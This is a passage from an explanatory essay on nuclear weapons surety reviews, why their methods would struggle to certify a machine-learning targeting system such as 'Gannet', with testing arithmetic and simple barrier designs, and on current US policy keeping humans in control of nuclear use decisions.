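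The results were mixed. The two departments set up a joint advisory committee on surety, as the panel had proposed. In September 1991 President Bush ordered the elimination of ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including the artillery shells. By 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group that favours a smaller arsenal, judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved, partly because the military had retired older weapons. The end of the Cold War may have contributed as much to those retirements as the panel did. The Navy kept the W88, which still uses conventional explosive.

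Two government reviews had already raised many of the same problems, but the panel reported publicly to the committee that helps set the Pentagon's budget. Similarly, three outsiders with full access to Gannet might repeat what a worried engineer had already written in a memo, but their report could still be useful if Congress read it.

### What the reviews have missed

A nuclear weapon can meet the limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion and still cause a disaster. In accidents in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosive in nuclear bombs went off and scattered plutonium. In 1990 the Drell panel found that there was still no numerical limit for this kind of accident.

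People also break rules that reviewers have approved. In August 2007 an Air Force crew at Minot, North Dakota, loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised the warheads were real. Minot's bomb wing failed a surety inspection the following May, and a missile wing in Montana failed one in August 2013.

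The inspectors deserve credit for failing these units, because a unit must pass to keep its certification. But the services may leave up to two years between inspections, and a mistake like the Minot crew's, which took one morning, can happen in that time.

### Where the method breaks for a learned system

If the Air Force put a learned system like Gannet where it could start or alter a launch signal, the system's weights would probably count as software, because the Air Force's definition includes data files and external parameters that affect what a weapon system does. The system could satisfy some of the rules. With fixed weights, it would not modify itself, and engineers could make it give the same picture the same score every time.

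Gannet would fail the rule about readable source code, since nobody can read millions of weights. It would pass the usual test for unused code, in which reviewers run a program on many inputs and look for lines that never execute. But passing would show little, because nearly all of Gannet's code runs on every picture, whether or not the weights contain a serious mistake.

Reviewers also need a complete specification. In a cross-check analysis, they turn each safety requirement into smaller ones and test the software against them. "Flag every launcher" is a requirement, but the contractor had to train Gannet to do it because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels make a launcher.

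Gannet also has no equivalent of the weak link, a component that engineers know will fail first in a fire because they chose its material. If smoke covers the lens, Gannet still produces a score, and nobody knows beforehand whether that score will be low. A second network doesn't add an independent layer if both networks were trained on the same footage and both respond to trees.

The configuration doesn't stay still either. If the contractor retrained Gannet monthly, 60 versions would pass between two five-yearly reviews.

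Without an argument from the parts, reviewers can only count failures. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this chance to be no more than 5%. That requires pn to be about 3, which means about 3/p trials without a failure. The table assumes that Gannet scores 1,000 pictures a second and that a person needs 30 seconds to work out the right answer for each.

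| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Computing time | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 50 minutes | About 12 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 3 billion | 35 days | About 12,500 working years |

One failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p. The pictures would also have to represent the places and conditions where Gannet will work, so three million frames of the same 200 trucks wouldn't be enough. The labels would need to be almost perfect, because even one mistake in 1,000 would produce about 3,000 apparent failures to investigate across three million pictures.

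Testers would have to repeat all this after each retraining. They could reuse the labels if they kept the pictures secret and the conditions stayed the same. Even then, the 35 days of computing would take longer than the month between versions. More computers would shorten the computing time but would not provide new pictures.

Even these numbers make the learned system look better than it is, because the strictest nuclear limit applies to a weapon's whole lifetime rather than to each decision. A model that made 1,000 decisions a day for 20 years would make 7.3 million decisions. To keep the chance of any failure below one in a billion, it would have to fail less than once in about seven quadrillion decisions.

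Few people would require a targeting tool supervised by an officer to meet such figures. They matter if someone proposes using a learned system where a single error could set off a nuclear weapon, because no feasible amount of testing could show that the system meets them.

### Simple barriers around a model

Nuclear engineers have a good argument that nobody needs to prove a model safe if a simple barrier keeps it from causing harm. Instead of proving that a bomber's wiring will never short-circuit, they install a strong link, a device that keeps stray current from reaching the weapon's detonators.

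The Air Force's manual already applies this idea to software. Developers may frequently update programs that have no role in launch signals, provided that the critical software accepts no input from them. The critical software can send status information to these less trusted programs over a one-way connection. The manual also suggests a small, single-purpose device that switches off the critical functions if it stops receiving a regular message from the main processor.

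A similar barrier for Gannet might be a short program that blocks any recommendation to strike a site that is on a protected list or whose file contains no recent information. Independent reviewers could read every line of the program, and it would keep working however often the contractor retrained the model. It might have blocked a recommendation to strike the school in Minab, whose entry had been wrong for about a decade, if the database recorded the age of its information and commanders couldn't override the block.

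The barrier could enforce only rules that someone can write down. If 300 of Gannet's 1,998 false flags were at protected sites, the barrier would stop those 300 and let the other 1,698 through.

Gannet also lacks an obviously safe state. A bomb that does nothing is safe, and the Air Force's manual treats a failure to launch as a problem of reliability, not safety. But if Gannet fails to flag a launcher, that launcher may fire at troops. Every rule that blocks more flags will probably block some correct ones, so the Air Force would have to weigh deaths from wrong flags against deaths from missed launchers, a choice that surety engineers mostly avoid before launch.

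### AI in nuclear command

Under the 2024 surety instruction, only the President can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including checks that orders are genuine and the requirement for human action to carry out the President's decisions. The act doesn't set an error rate or prescribe a test. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

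The military still wants AI for other nuclear work. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports on a 2025 symposium where Air Force and Space Force officers discussed using it in the network that carries nuclear orders and warnings. AI could also help with intelligence, maintenance and logistics. The officers said that humans would always be in the loop or at least on it, and that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons. A person in the loop has to act before anything happens, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. Having someone on the loop gives much less protection if there are only minutes to decide.

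The software rules require more than a human "on the loop", because every signal that arms or launches a weapon must begin with a human action. But they protect the signal after someone has made a decision, and do little to check the information behind that decision. The Air Force's manual doesn't require safety certification for aircraft mission planning software, reasoning that an operator shows human intent by entering the target into the weapon system. If an AI tool recommended the wrong target and a tired officer entered it, the strong links and certified software would process it as a genuine order. Surety reviewers could catch such a mistake only if they also examined the planning tool, and if that tool used machine learning, they would again have to rely on counting failures.
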